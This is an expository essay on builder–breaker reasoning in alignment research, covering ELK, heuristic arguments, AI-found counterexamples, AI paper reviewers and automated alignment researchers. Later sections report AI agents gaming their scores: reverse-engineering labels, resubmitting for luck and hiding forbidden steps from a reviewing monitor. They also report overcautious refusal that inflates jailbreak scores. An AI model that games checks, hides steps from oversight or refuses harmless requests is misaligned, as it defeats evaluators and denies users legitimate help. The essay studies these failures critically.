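Demski's safety margin is a way to judge the arguments that remain when the breaker finds no counterexample. It is the number of assumptions that can fail while some argument for safety still holds. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he points out that a single convincing argument has a margin of zero, because it fails if any of its assumptions is false. He would be delighted to have one such argument for even a single safety measure, but he would then want to raise the margin.

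Suppose three assumptions each have an independent 95 per cent chance of being true. An argument that needs two of them has about a 90 per cent chance of holding. If three arguments each use a different pair, the chance that at least one holds is 99.3 per cent. Cryptographers get a similar benefit when they combine an old cipher with a new one so that an eavesdropper has to break both. Anyone who had combined SIKE with a sound cipher in this way would have kept their messages secret even after SIKE was broken.

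The gain depends on the assumptions failing independently. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that a single misconception makes all three false, the chance that no argument holds rises from 0.7 to 2.7 per cent. More arguments from people who share the misconception wouldn't reduce this extra risk, just as adding breakers with the same blind spot doesn't raise the limit on how much their failure to find a counterexample can show.

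When a claimed margin is above zero, a breaker can test it more usefully by looking for one situation that violates several of the assumptions at once than by targeting any single assumption.

Sometimes a breaker feels that a plan is doomed but can find only small technical objections to it. Demski thinks the breaker should raise them anyway, because they improve the plan if the feeling is wrong and slowly rule out specific versions, one at a time, if it is right. By the rules of the game, a plan that has met every stated objection has survived. If its breakers still expect it to fail, their doubts are a reason to give it a lower p.

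### Believing without a proof

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) played the game on ELK, it reached neither of the two endings. The breaker had a counterexample to every strategy, but the counterexamples relied heavily on the assumption that honest translation is far harder than simulating a person, and nobody had shown that honest reporting was impossible. ARC then released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper about how to reason carefully about a mathematical claim that nobody has proved, an open problem that ARC described as central to its approach to ELK.

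The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. If X and Y are the quantities and E stands for the average, the default estimate is:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Mathematicians reason like this about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number N, roughly one number in ln N (the natural logarithm of N) is prime. If N and N + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln N)², which adds up to about 6,200 pairs below a million. But a prime N above 2 is odd, so N + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Corrections for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and every later prime raise the estimate to about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but this argument gives mathematicians a good reason to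 believe it.

This kind of argument is called a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it can change when somebody points out a connection it left out. A proposal that has survived the game is in a similar position, except that a heuristic argument yields a number and shows which connections it includes. To change the number, a breaker has to name a missing connection and can't simply suppose that a coincidence occurs.

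True observations can still mislead if someone mentions only the connections that push an estimate up and leaves out those that push it down. The paper asks whether there is a general procedure, which it calls a heuristic estimator, that accepts good arguments without being misled by spurious ones. It lists properties such a procedure should have, but no candidate known at the time had them all.

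ARC hoped that arguments like these could explain a neural network's behaviour, not only facts about numbers. In ordinary scenes, the SmartVault's predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there. If a plan fakes the picture, the forecast is the same, but that explanation no longer accounts for it. A system that checked the explanation could raise an alarm without anyone understanding the trick or labelling an example of it. The check also wouldn't need the direct translator, whose possible complexity was the basis for most of the breaker's replies.

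A breaker could still object that unusual but harmless events have new explanations too. A new guard might protect the diamond in a way that never came up in training, and an alarm that sounded for every such event would be of little use. The builder would need to tell the guard from the thief by how the predictor arrives at its forecast.

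## AI systems as the breaker

An AI breaker would help most if it noticed flaws that people overlook, because adding more people with the same habits does little for a search. Its objections would also have to be right often enough to justify the work of checking them. In mathematics and programming, a reader or a computer can often settle whether a counterexample works, but the judges of an alignment proposal usually have only a story about how it could fail. Most of the evidence that AI systems make good breakers comes from fields where checking is easy, and there is less of it where checking is harder.

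### Graphs and faulty programs

One way of searching for counterexamples involves no language model at all. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a program that builds networks of points and lines (graphs) one choice at a time, scores each by how close it comes to breaking a conjecture, and trains itself to imitate the best ones. The conjecture in question said that for any connected graph with n points,

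λ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's matrix of connections, and μ is the largest number of lines that share no endpoints. At 19 points the program found a graph with λ = √10 and μ = 2. Their sum is about 5.162, below the conjectured minimum of about 5.243, so the conjecture is false. Two hubs with eight points attached to each, joined through one further point, give these values, and a student could confirm them by hand. The program had no built-in knowledge of graphs, but it did have a score that separated near misses from hopeless cases, whereas an alignment breaker has no such score.

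Language models were poor breakers at first, even with a computer to check their answers. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, treated a claim as a set of conditions H and a conclusion P, where every input x that meets H must also satisfy P. A counterexample is an input x* for which

H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false

The REFUTE benchmark consists of 324 faulty programs submitted to Codeforces, a site for programming contests. H is the problem's list of rules for valid inputs, and P is that the program gives the right output. The model has to write a script that prints an input on which the program fails. A computer checks that the input obeys the rules, then compares the faulty program's output with that of a correct one.

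To collect subtle mistakes, Sinha and colleagues gave priority to programs that had passed every official test before somebody found an input that broke them. They excluded 58 programs that a model could break with random inputs, without seeing the code. In February 2025, the best model they tried, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for about 9 per cent of the programs, although it could solve nearly half of the problems itself, judging by its contest rating. Showing it a correct solution barely helped, so finding the flaw in somebody else's answer apparently took a different skill from finding the answer.

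### The conjectures of 2026

By the middle of 2026, AI systems were refuting conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. Sra (2026), in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*, lists ten that people claimed AI had disproved that year, and adds more than 15 counterexamples, many to less famous statements, that he collected over 12 months of work with OpenAI's GPT Pro models. His collection has three rules for admission:

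- Somebody must have stated the claim in public before the search began, so that nobody can invent a claim in order to refute it.
- The counterexample must respect every condition of the original claim.
- Other people must be able to verify it, for example by exact arithmetic or with a program that checks proofs.

Some of the checks are very short. One open question was whether, for a certain family of polynomials, one coefficient could be more than five times another. GPT-5 Pro found one with coefficients of 7,125 and 1,281, and five times 1,281 is only 6,405.

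The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Under the conjecture, if such a map's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample in July that works in three or more dimensions. An explicit map refutes the conjecture if its determinant is a non-zero constant and it sends two different points to the same place, because it then has no inverse. The two-dimensional case remains open.

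Other disproofs need experts to check them. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε above zero. Nine mathematicians then verified a shorter argument and published it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), where ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With ε this small, the bound guarantees twice as many pairs as points only once the number of points has about 10³⁷ digits, so the result can't be checked by drawing the points and counting pairs.

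The mathematicians also improved the argument. The model had used many prime numbers, and Will Sawin saw that one was enough. The ingredients came from published work in algebraic number theory, but people working on Erdős's question didn't usually use them, and perhaps most experts believed the conjecture. Similarly, the attackers of the SIKE cipher needed a theorem that had been in print for 25 years. Here the AI breaker brought different habits, as a second group of human breakers might have.

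People still did much of the work. *Calabi-Yau at 50* notes that serious mathematicians, who knew what to ask and could recognise an answer, prompted nearly all of these results.

### Five hours on one conjecture

*Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (Ge, Xie et al., 2026) studies a July 2026 conversation between the mathematician Dmitry Rybin and ChatGPT. The public transcript of their search shows how a model can generate candidates, test them and learn from the failures.

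The conjecture is about sending shipments from one depot through a network of roads. Planning is easier if each shipment can split among several routes, but real shipments often have to stay whole. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved in 1999 that one can always replace a split plan with one that keeps each shipment whole and raises no road's load by more than the size of the largest shipment. Goemans conjectured that this is possible without raising the total cost.

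ChatGPT's counterexample has seven points, nine roads and three shipments. Each shipment can take either a route with one toll road or a free route. In the split plan, it uses both:

| Shipment | Size | Units on the toll route | Toll per unit | Units on the free route | Toll if the whole shipment pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 30 |

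The split plan costs 20 + 18 + 20 = 58. The free routes overlap on three roads, which carry 24, 14 and 9 units in the split plan. The largest shipment is 15 units, so a whole plan may put at most 15 more units on each road, for limits of 39, 29 and 24. Sending any two shipments by their free routes breaks one of these limits. Shipments 1 and 2 bring the first road to 40 units, because shipment 3 uses it either way. Shipments 1 and 3 put 30 units on the second road, and shipments 2 and 3 put 25 on the third. At most one shipment can go free and the other two cost 30 each, so every permitted whole plan costs at least 60.

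Rybin's four prompts contained no mathematics beyond the name of the conjecture. He asked for a structured counterexample, told the model to continue, asked for a strategy based on a deeper understanding of the problem, and told it that he had seen enough partial results. The model reasoned for 53, 89, 94 and 88 minutes, respectively.

In the first round, the model designed small pieces of network, each meant to create one conflict between routes, and tried to join them up. It also worked out that any candidate can be tested exactly by checking whether the split plan is a weighted average of the permitted whole plans. If it is, at least one of those whole plans costs no more than the split plan, and the candidate fails. The model reported testing 7,248 small networks and 378 larger random ones, and none was a counterexample. Joining the pieces had opened extra routes, and the apparent counterexamples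 disappeared once the model counted those routes.

Over the next two rounds, it began to draw general lessons from the failures. It established, for example, that no counterexample can have shipments that are all the same size. The seven-point network appeared in the fourth round. To keep the sizes unequal without too many unknowns, the model made the two outer shipments equal. Let β be the size of the middle shipment relative to the others, q the share of it that goes free, and r the free share of each outer shipment. The model then needed

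β(1 − q) > r,  2r + βq < 1,  2r + q > 1

The first two conditions prevent any two shipments from going free together. Every permitted whole plan then has at most one free shipment, so the three free shares add up to at most 1 in any average of such plans. The third condition makes their sum exceed 1 in the split plan. In the final network, β is 2/3, r is 1/3 and q is 2/5, so the sum is 16/15.

Ge and colleagues later proved that these conditions are exactly the right ones for the symmetrical case. They also calculated that even with the right network, only about 1 in 1.2 million choices of the remaining numbers gives a counterexample. The transcript doesn't show how the model picked that network. Ge and colleagues place the model's search somewhere between brute force and theory.

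The exact test let the model learn from thousands of failures without asking anyone. An ELK breaker would have to debate each failure with the builder.

### Proofs and papers

A new proof gives a breaker less help, because it may take a person days to read every line. Google built a reviewer called the Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a manuscript into sections, has AI agents examine each one, and combines their reports. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, describe how authors used it on their own papers before submitting them to two conferences, STOC for theoretical computer science and ICML for machine learning. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers, and 857 authors answered a survey:

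| Share of authors who said the tool | STOC (124 answers) | ICML (733 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Gave feedback that was mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |

More than four in ten STOC authors didn't regard the feedback as mostly grounded, yet nine in ten found it helpful. An author who knows the proof can probably dismiss a false objection quickly, and catching one real error can save a paper. One author wrote of a bug that had "evaded us for months" and took seven or eight pages to repair. The survey figures are shares of authors, so they don't show what proportion of the objections were false. Google ran the survey, and people who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer.

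Jayaram and colleagues also ran the tool on 26 published papers in mathematics and computer science that contained 29 known errors, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. A single pass by Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55 per cent of the errors, and the full tool found 90 per cent. The researchers do not report the number of false alarms in this test.

Planting errors in some copies of a paper and leaving others clean lets a test measure both detection and false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave these and clean copies to 12 AI reviewers. The mathematical errors ranged from subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as a formula whose units don't match. The team's own reviewer, Skepthical, checks mathematics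 with computer algebra and numbers by running code. It found 71 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 77 per cent in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61 and 81 per cent.

The choice of model mattered most. Given only a one-sentence request for a referee's report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60 per cent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12 per cent. On the clean copies, most reviewers had a false-positive rate below 10 per cent, and the false alarms came mainly from objections to the mathematics. AI models also planted the errors and largely decided which ones the reviewers had caught, so any blind spots those models share affect the figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models tested, planted the errors in the machine-learning papers.

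Errors of reasoning were harder to find in the *ProReviewer* (2026) test, which used 115 papers that each had one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system found 27 per cent of the alterations. It ran on a small model, and none of the other systems used the strongest models of 2026, so AI reviewers may be able to find many more. In some of the failures, the system recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

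In another test, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), all the systems struggled with errors of omission, and 7 of the 100 errors went undetected by every system. No system raised the possibility that a study had taken measurements it didn't report. A builder who relies on an unstated assumption makes a similar omission, and ARC's breaker wins many rounds by noticing such an assumption.

It's also unclear how often AI reviewers raise points that human reviewers miss. AAAI-26 gave authors AI reviews alongside human ones, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that authors had mixed views on whether the AI reviews raised points missing from the human ones.

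 The survey behind *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) drew 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and organisers, all of whom had chosen to answer.

### Arguments that no calculation can settle

There is little published evidence on how models do against a complete alignment proposal or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the alignment breaker's job than any of the tests on papers. It contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects that include AI safety, decision theory and ethics. The texts deal with questions where nobody has the right answer or an agreed method of finding it, but where people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Whether an imagined AI system is plausible is often such a question.

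People rated each critique on how central its target was to the text, how well it attacked that target, whether its claims were correct and how clear it was. They also gave it an overall score. One text contains an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what she believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. The better critique, which the raters scored between 0.95 and 1, was that the moral claim enters with the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones.

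Cooper and colleagues compared how models and people ranked critiques of the same text. Their error measure counts wrongly ordered pairs, giving more weight to worse mistakes. GPT-5 scored 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers suspect that companies train this reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to ranking critiques.

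These scores are from 2025 and measure how well models judge critiques, not how well they write them. A breaker needs some of the same judgement to choose which of its own objections to raise. About half of the critiques came from models, and those were disproportionately weak. However, they aren't a fair sample of what models write, because Cooper and colleagues picked many of them because the best AI judges disagreed about them.

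### What somebody can check

A model that attacks an ELK proposal has to meet the same three conditions as a human breaker, and its story has to be plausible. How much of this anyone can check depends on the form of the story. Suppose the model writes its imagined predictor as a small Bayes net and its reporter as a program:

| What the breaker has to show | What a computer can check | What people still have to judge |
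|---|---|---|
| The model understands the question | Whether it predicts people's answers to questions about what the words mean | Whether those questions covered enough cases |
| Its answer is unambiguously wrong | Whether the answer contradicts the diamond's position in the net | Whether anyone could dispute that this is theft |
| It knows the answer is wrong | Whether its forecast changes when the theft variable changes | Whether that dependence counts as knowing |
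| Training could produce it | Whether it matches every training label | Whether training on a real network could end up there |

The owner of the vault can make the judgement about theft without technical training. The judgement about knowledge needs someone who has thought about ELK. Only people who know how networks train can say much about the last judgement, and they may disagree, as Demski and Turner did. If the model gives its counterexample in prose, people also have to check everything in the middle column.

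It would make sense to ask an AI breaker for a toy world worked out in detail, like ARC's version of the vault in the Game of Life, along with its counterexample story. This would expose contradictions in the story, but a consistent toy world can still be a poor guide to real neural networks.

### Invented flaws and missed ones

AI breakers often report flaws that aren't there. When Sinha and colleagues told models to look for failing inputs by random search, an average of 35 per cent of attempts ended with an invalid counterexample, mostly because the model had compared the program being tested with a faulty one it had written itself. Authors who used Google's tool complained that it sometimes called a correct proof wrong. Sra mentions an allegation that an AI system's claimed disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture is invalid because the system used a group that the conjecture excludes,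 without saying so. The equivalent error in alignment would be a counterexample to a proposal that the builder never made.

In mathematics an invented counterexample fails as soon as somebody checks it, but under the worst-case standard a story counts until somebody shows that it's implausible. A model that easily invents plausible stories therefore leaves the builder to refute each one. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, if a model raises ten issues each time it reads a paper and has a one in ten chance of including a critical error, a person has to go through about a hundred issues to find one. Rating a critique of a short text took Cooper and colleagues 5 to 15 minutes, and at that rate a hundred critiques would take 8 to 25 hours.

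A second model can remove some of the false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker for published AI papers in which one model lists objective mistakes and another removes the false ones. Both were GPT-5, so they could easily have shared a misunderstanding.

An objection can also be correct but barely matter. One text in Cooper and colleagues' dataset is an argument for approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, on the grounds that it frees voters from thinking strategically. One critique is that a voter still has to decide strategically whether to approve of a second favourite. Four raters scored this critique 0.96 to 1 for correctness but only 0.33 to 0.5 for centrality, and about 0.3 overall. Demski recommends that a breaker raise small objections anyway, because they improve the plan. That advice suits a person with a few small objections better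 than a model that can generate hundreds.

Models can miss the main weakness of work that looks competent. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) compares an automated scorer with the decisions of human reviewers. The scorer's worst overestimates tended to be for papers that reviewers had rejected over their main contribution. It rated one such paper highly for its writing and execution, while a reviewer called the method "an arguably trivial combination" of existing techniques. An alignment proposal can likewise be well written but rest on an idea that a known counterexample defeats.

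Some models accept an author's claims without checking them. In one of the papers with known errors, a single pass by Gemini accepted a false statement about spaces of operators, while Google's full tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. Cooper and colleagues had worried that training newer models to please users might make them worse critics, but their rankings showed no sign of this. The wording of the request probably matters too. Rybin told ChatGPT to construct a counterexample, which gave it no reason to agree with Goemans. The same instruction encourages a model to invent a flaw when the proposal is sound.

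Finally, a model may return a published counterexample in a new form. Ge and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a counterexample whose network was "genuinely different" from Rybin's. After about 75 minutes it returned a valid one with four destinations, but removing one destination left Rybin's network. They then defined technically what would count as containing Rybin's network, and the model found a counterexample that didn't contain it. It could do this repeatedly when it had their theory of why such counterexamples work. When they gave it only the basic problem in a new conversation, it went back to Rybin's structure.

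People's contributions can also be hard to separate from the model's. After the unit-distance result, four mathematicians used similar ideas to disprove a conjecture about sums and products of numbers. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) discusses a transcript in which GPT-5.5 Pro also disproved it. A key prompt had given the model the unit-distance proof and told it to use the same approach, so the paper treats the transcript as a human-guided test rather than an independent discovery.

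ARC's counterexamples have been public since 2021, and a model trained on internet text has probably seen the human simulator described many times. It could still save researchers work by checking new proposals against the known list, since many entries in ARC's contest failed because of counterexamples ARC had already described or small variations on them. But a proposal that passes this check may have flaws that aren't on the list.

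## AI systems as the builder

An AI builder, like the AI breakers that search for mathematical counterexamples, learns fastest when a computer can grade each attempt. Some alignment proposals allow this. For example, developers can test a recipe for making a small model flatter its users less by running it and counting the flattering answers. But a strategy for ELK has to work in cases where nobody can supply the correct answer, so people have to judge it by argument instead.

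### Building for a score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents a problem that stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A strong model has to learn a task from a weak model's labels, which are often wrong. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 on a set of chat answers. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and were free to invent new methods, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another of their methods failed on code. When the researchers tried a third in Anthropic's own training system, the gain was within the noise.

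Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten faults that a released model might plausibly have. For each fault, they kept back one test that the agents never saw:

| Failure | What the model does | What the hidden test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | The user pushes back over several turns |
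| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in the data it processes | The model is using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | New text-based games |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressed | A new incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
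| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | A different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics in a game |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

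Five agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitoring model then read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their results and built on each other's code.

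For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a low share on one benchmark reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. A method that closes 90, 90 and 1 per cent of three gaps scores about 20 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of about 60 per cent. If any share is zero or negative, the overall score is zero.

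For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods the researchers picked for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, but this check caught only large losses. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

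They also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the faults. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

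Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison. The people submitted ideas without ever seeing a score, so they couldn't improve them. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, which inflates it. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 82 per cent of the gap in one run, compared with an average of 20 per cent for six people's ideas. But it puts the agents' best method only 20 per cent ahead of the best human one. At their core, both methods trained the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

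In an early test of a weaker model aligning a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap on an audit covering the ten faults, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the result is little evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover.

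### The score as a fixed breaker

These studies use a set of benchmarks as the breaker, but the test cases are the same for every proposal, whatever its weak points. A builder's proposal can therefore pass every benchmark and still fail on a case they don't include.

Chen and colleagues showed this with prompt injection. They scored one team of agents on a single benchmark, where the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the trained model did worse than the original. The agents had proposed a defence against planted instructions, but it worked only against the kind in the first benchmark. To expose this weakness, a breaker would only have had to describe an attacker who worked differently.

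The same thing happened with jailbreaks. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and the winning methods had an average effect close to zero on the benchmarks they weren't developed on. Another weakness was that a model can resist jailbreaks by refusing nearly everything. On one benchmark, the methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1 per cent of the gap, and the methods that didn't closed 28.6 per cent. The researchers had foreseen this and added a check that rejected overcautious models. In a later run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method scored 48.02 but failed the check, and the best method that passed scored 21.61.

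Each check of this kind is a counterexample that a person thought of in advance and turned into a program. Every later proposal has to survive it, as every entry in ARC's contest had to survive the counterexamples on ARC's list. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but a version on Anthropic's alignment blog omits that qualifier from its title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

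A higher score may also stop indicating a safer model. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places in the ranking, using a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. The method in the middle of the ranking did about as well as the top-ranked one. The researchers draw no firm conclusion, because they tested only four methods on each of two faults.

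The builder can also exploit the scoring. In the weak-to-strong study, agents could submit answers as often as they liked, and some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong student. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and new ones appeared when the researchers tried to block them.

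In the later study, the monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. Only one flagged method, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for the fault it targeted. Anthropic thinks the monitors probably caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

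One remedy is a breaker that adapts. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system that starts with a single example of bad behaviour. One agent guesses what kind of question provokes it, tests the guess with harmful questions and harmless ones for comparison, and uses the results to form the next guess. Another agent then trains the model on some of these questions. On types of question that the system had set aside for testing, the rate of sycophantic answers fell to 5.3 per cent. On another group's benchmark, the sycophancy score fell only from 68 to 42 per cent, though the two tests measure different things and the figures aren't directly comparable. The agent that writes the questions finishes before training begins, so it never attacks the repaired model, as it would in a builder–breaker game.

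### Research that only people can judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI builders on questions that have no score. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model calls and a budget for experiments. One question was whether people can break a language model's personality down into traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a certain kind of model becomes less accurate on new data. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

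The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned ideas after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the detector ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who worked on the original paper, called this "a huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy.

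In the game's terms, that agent was claiming that no proposal can work, but it had only six separate failures and no single test case that explained them all.

A reviewing agent served as the breaker. It read successive drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. In its last review of the detector paper, it pointed out that six failed attempts didn't establish that the approach had no advantage. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Neither went back to step 1 of the round with a new strategy, although both had more than half of their budget for model calls left. So in these two cases a stronger AI breaker would probably have helped less than a builder that was better at judging when to start again.

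Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, although this agent did find real data to test on. They acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and that some of the team are known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself. The agents also had to hand in a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing, which may have encouraged the negative result. Neither question was an alignment proposal in ARC's sense, but an ELK builder needs the same judgement about when an idea can't be saved, and has no experimental results to help.

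#### A probe from an earlier round

One weak-to-strong agent's method came close to the subject of ELK. It used contrast-consistent search, the probe that Farquhar and colleagues had shown could pick up Alice's opinion instead of the truth. The agent compared the probe's answer on each training example with the weak teacher's label, and gave the example more weight if they agreed and very little if they disagreed. It then trained the strong model mostly on the trusted examples and refined it by rewarding confident, consistent answers. The method scored 0.93.

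Combining the two sources deals with part of the old counterexample. A probe that had learned to detect the word "banana" would often disagree with the teacher, and the method would give those examples little weight. But a breaker could suppose that the probe and the teacher's labels both reflect what people believe. Both would then indicate that the diamond is safe after an undetectable theft from the SmartVault, and the method would treat their agreement as a reason to trust the wrong answer. This failure couldn't show up in the score, which uses only questions whose answers the researchers already have.

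Chen and colleagues name ELK as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, and they chose faults with public benchmarks partly to avoid that difficulty. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe what could go wrong without such benchmarks, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. If people and AI systems find no way to align the next model, they know they have failed, but if they produce a convincing argument with a serious error that neither notices, they go ahead, wrongly confident that the model is safe. The reviewers easily spotted the errors in the two rejected papers, but they had spent months on the same questions.

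### What cheap proposals change

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, and paid their human researchers $150. If proposals become this cheap, the bottleneck will be finding out which ones are good. Wen and colleagues say that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing the evaluations. For problems like ELK, where nobody knows how to write the evaluation, the bottleneck would move to breaking and judging.

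Suppose one proposal in a hundred is sound, and the breaker misses a fifth of the flawed ones. If an AI system writes 1,000 proposals, about 10 are sound. Of the other 990, 198 survive, so the judges face 208 proposals, of which about one in 21 is sound. With 10,000 proposals, they would have ten times as many to read, in the same proportion. If a better breaker missed only one flawed proposal in fifty, about 20 of the original 990 would survive, and about one survivor in three would be sound.

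However, a person who writes ten proposals in that world has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a sound one, and if none is sound, no breaker or judge can help. A set of 1,000 independent proposals would almost certainly include one, so a strong builder also widens the search. Wen and colleagues think people wouldn't have considered some of the agents' ideas. One method chose training examples partly by whether examples that the strong model represents similarly had the same label. The researchers also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because agents might then produce methods that work but that people can't easily verify.

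The argument about a wider search depends on the proposals differing from one another, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. A thousand versions of one idea may all fail together, as the four code-based ciphers did. Starting each of five agents from a different human idea made the search more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and the results were no better. In Wen and colleagues' study, however, different starting directions led to faster progress and a higher final score.

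Chen and colleagues also tried rejecting any proposal that a model judged too predictable. The winning methods became more original than the human ideas. In the audit, the power-seeking method from this search was much safer than the one from the ordinary search, but the sycophancy method was worse. The researchers could use a score and an audit to find out which unusual idea had worked, whereas somebody would have to work that out by argument for an unusual ELK proposal.

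## Who judges when AI systems play both sides

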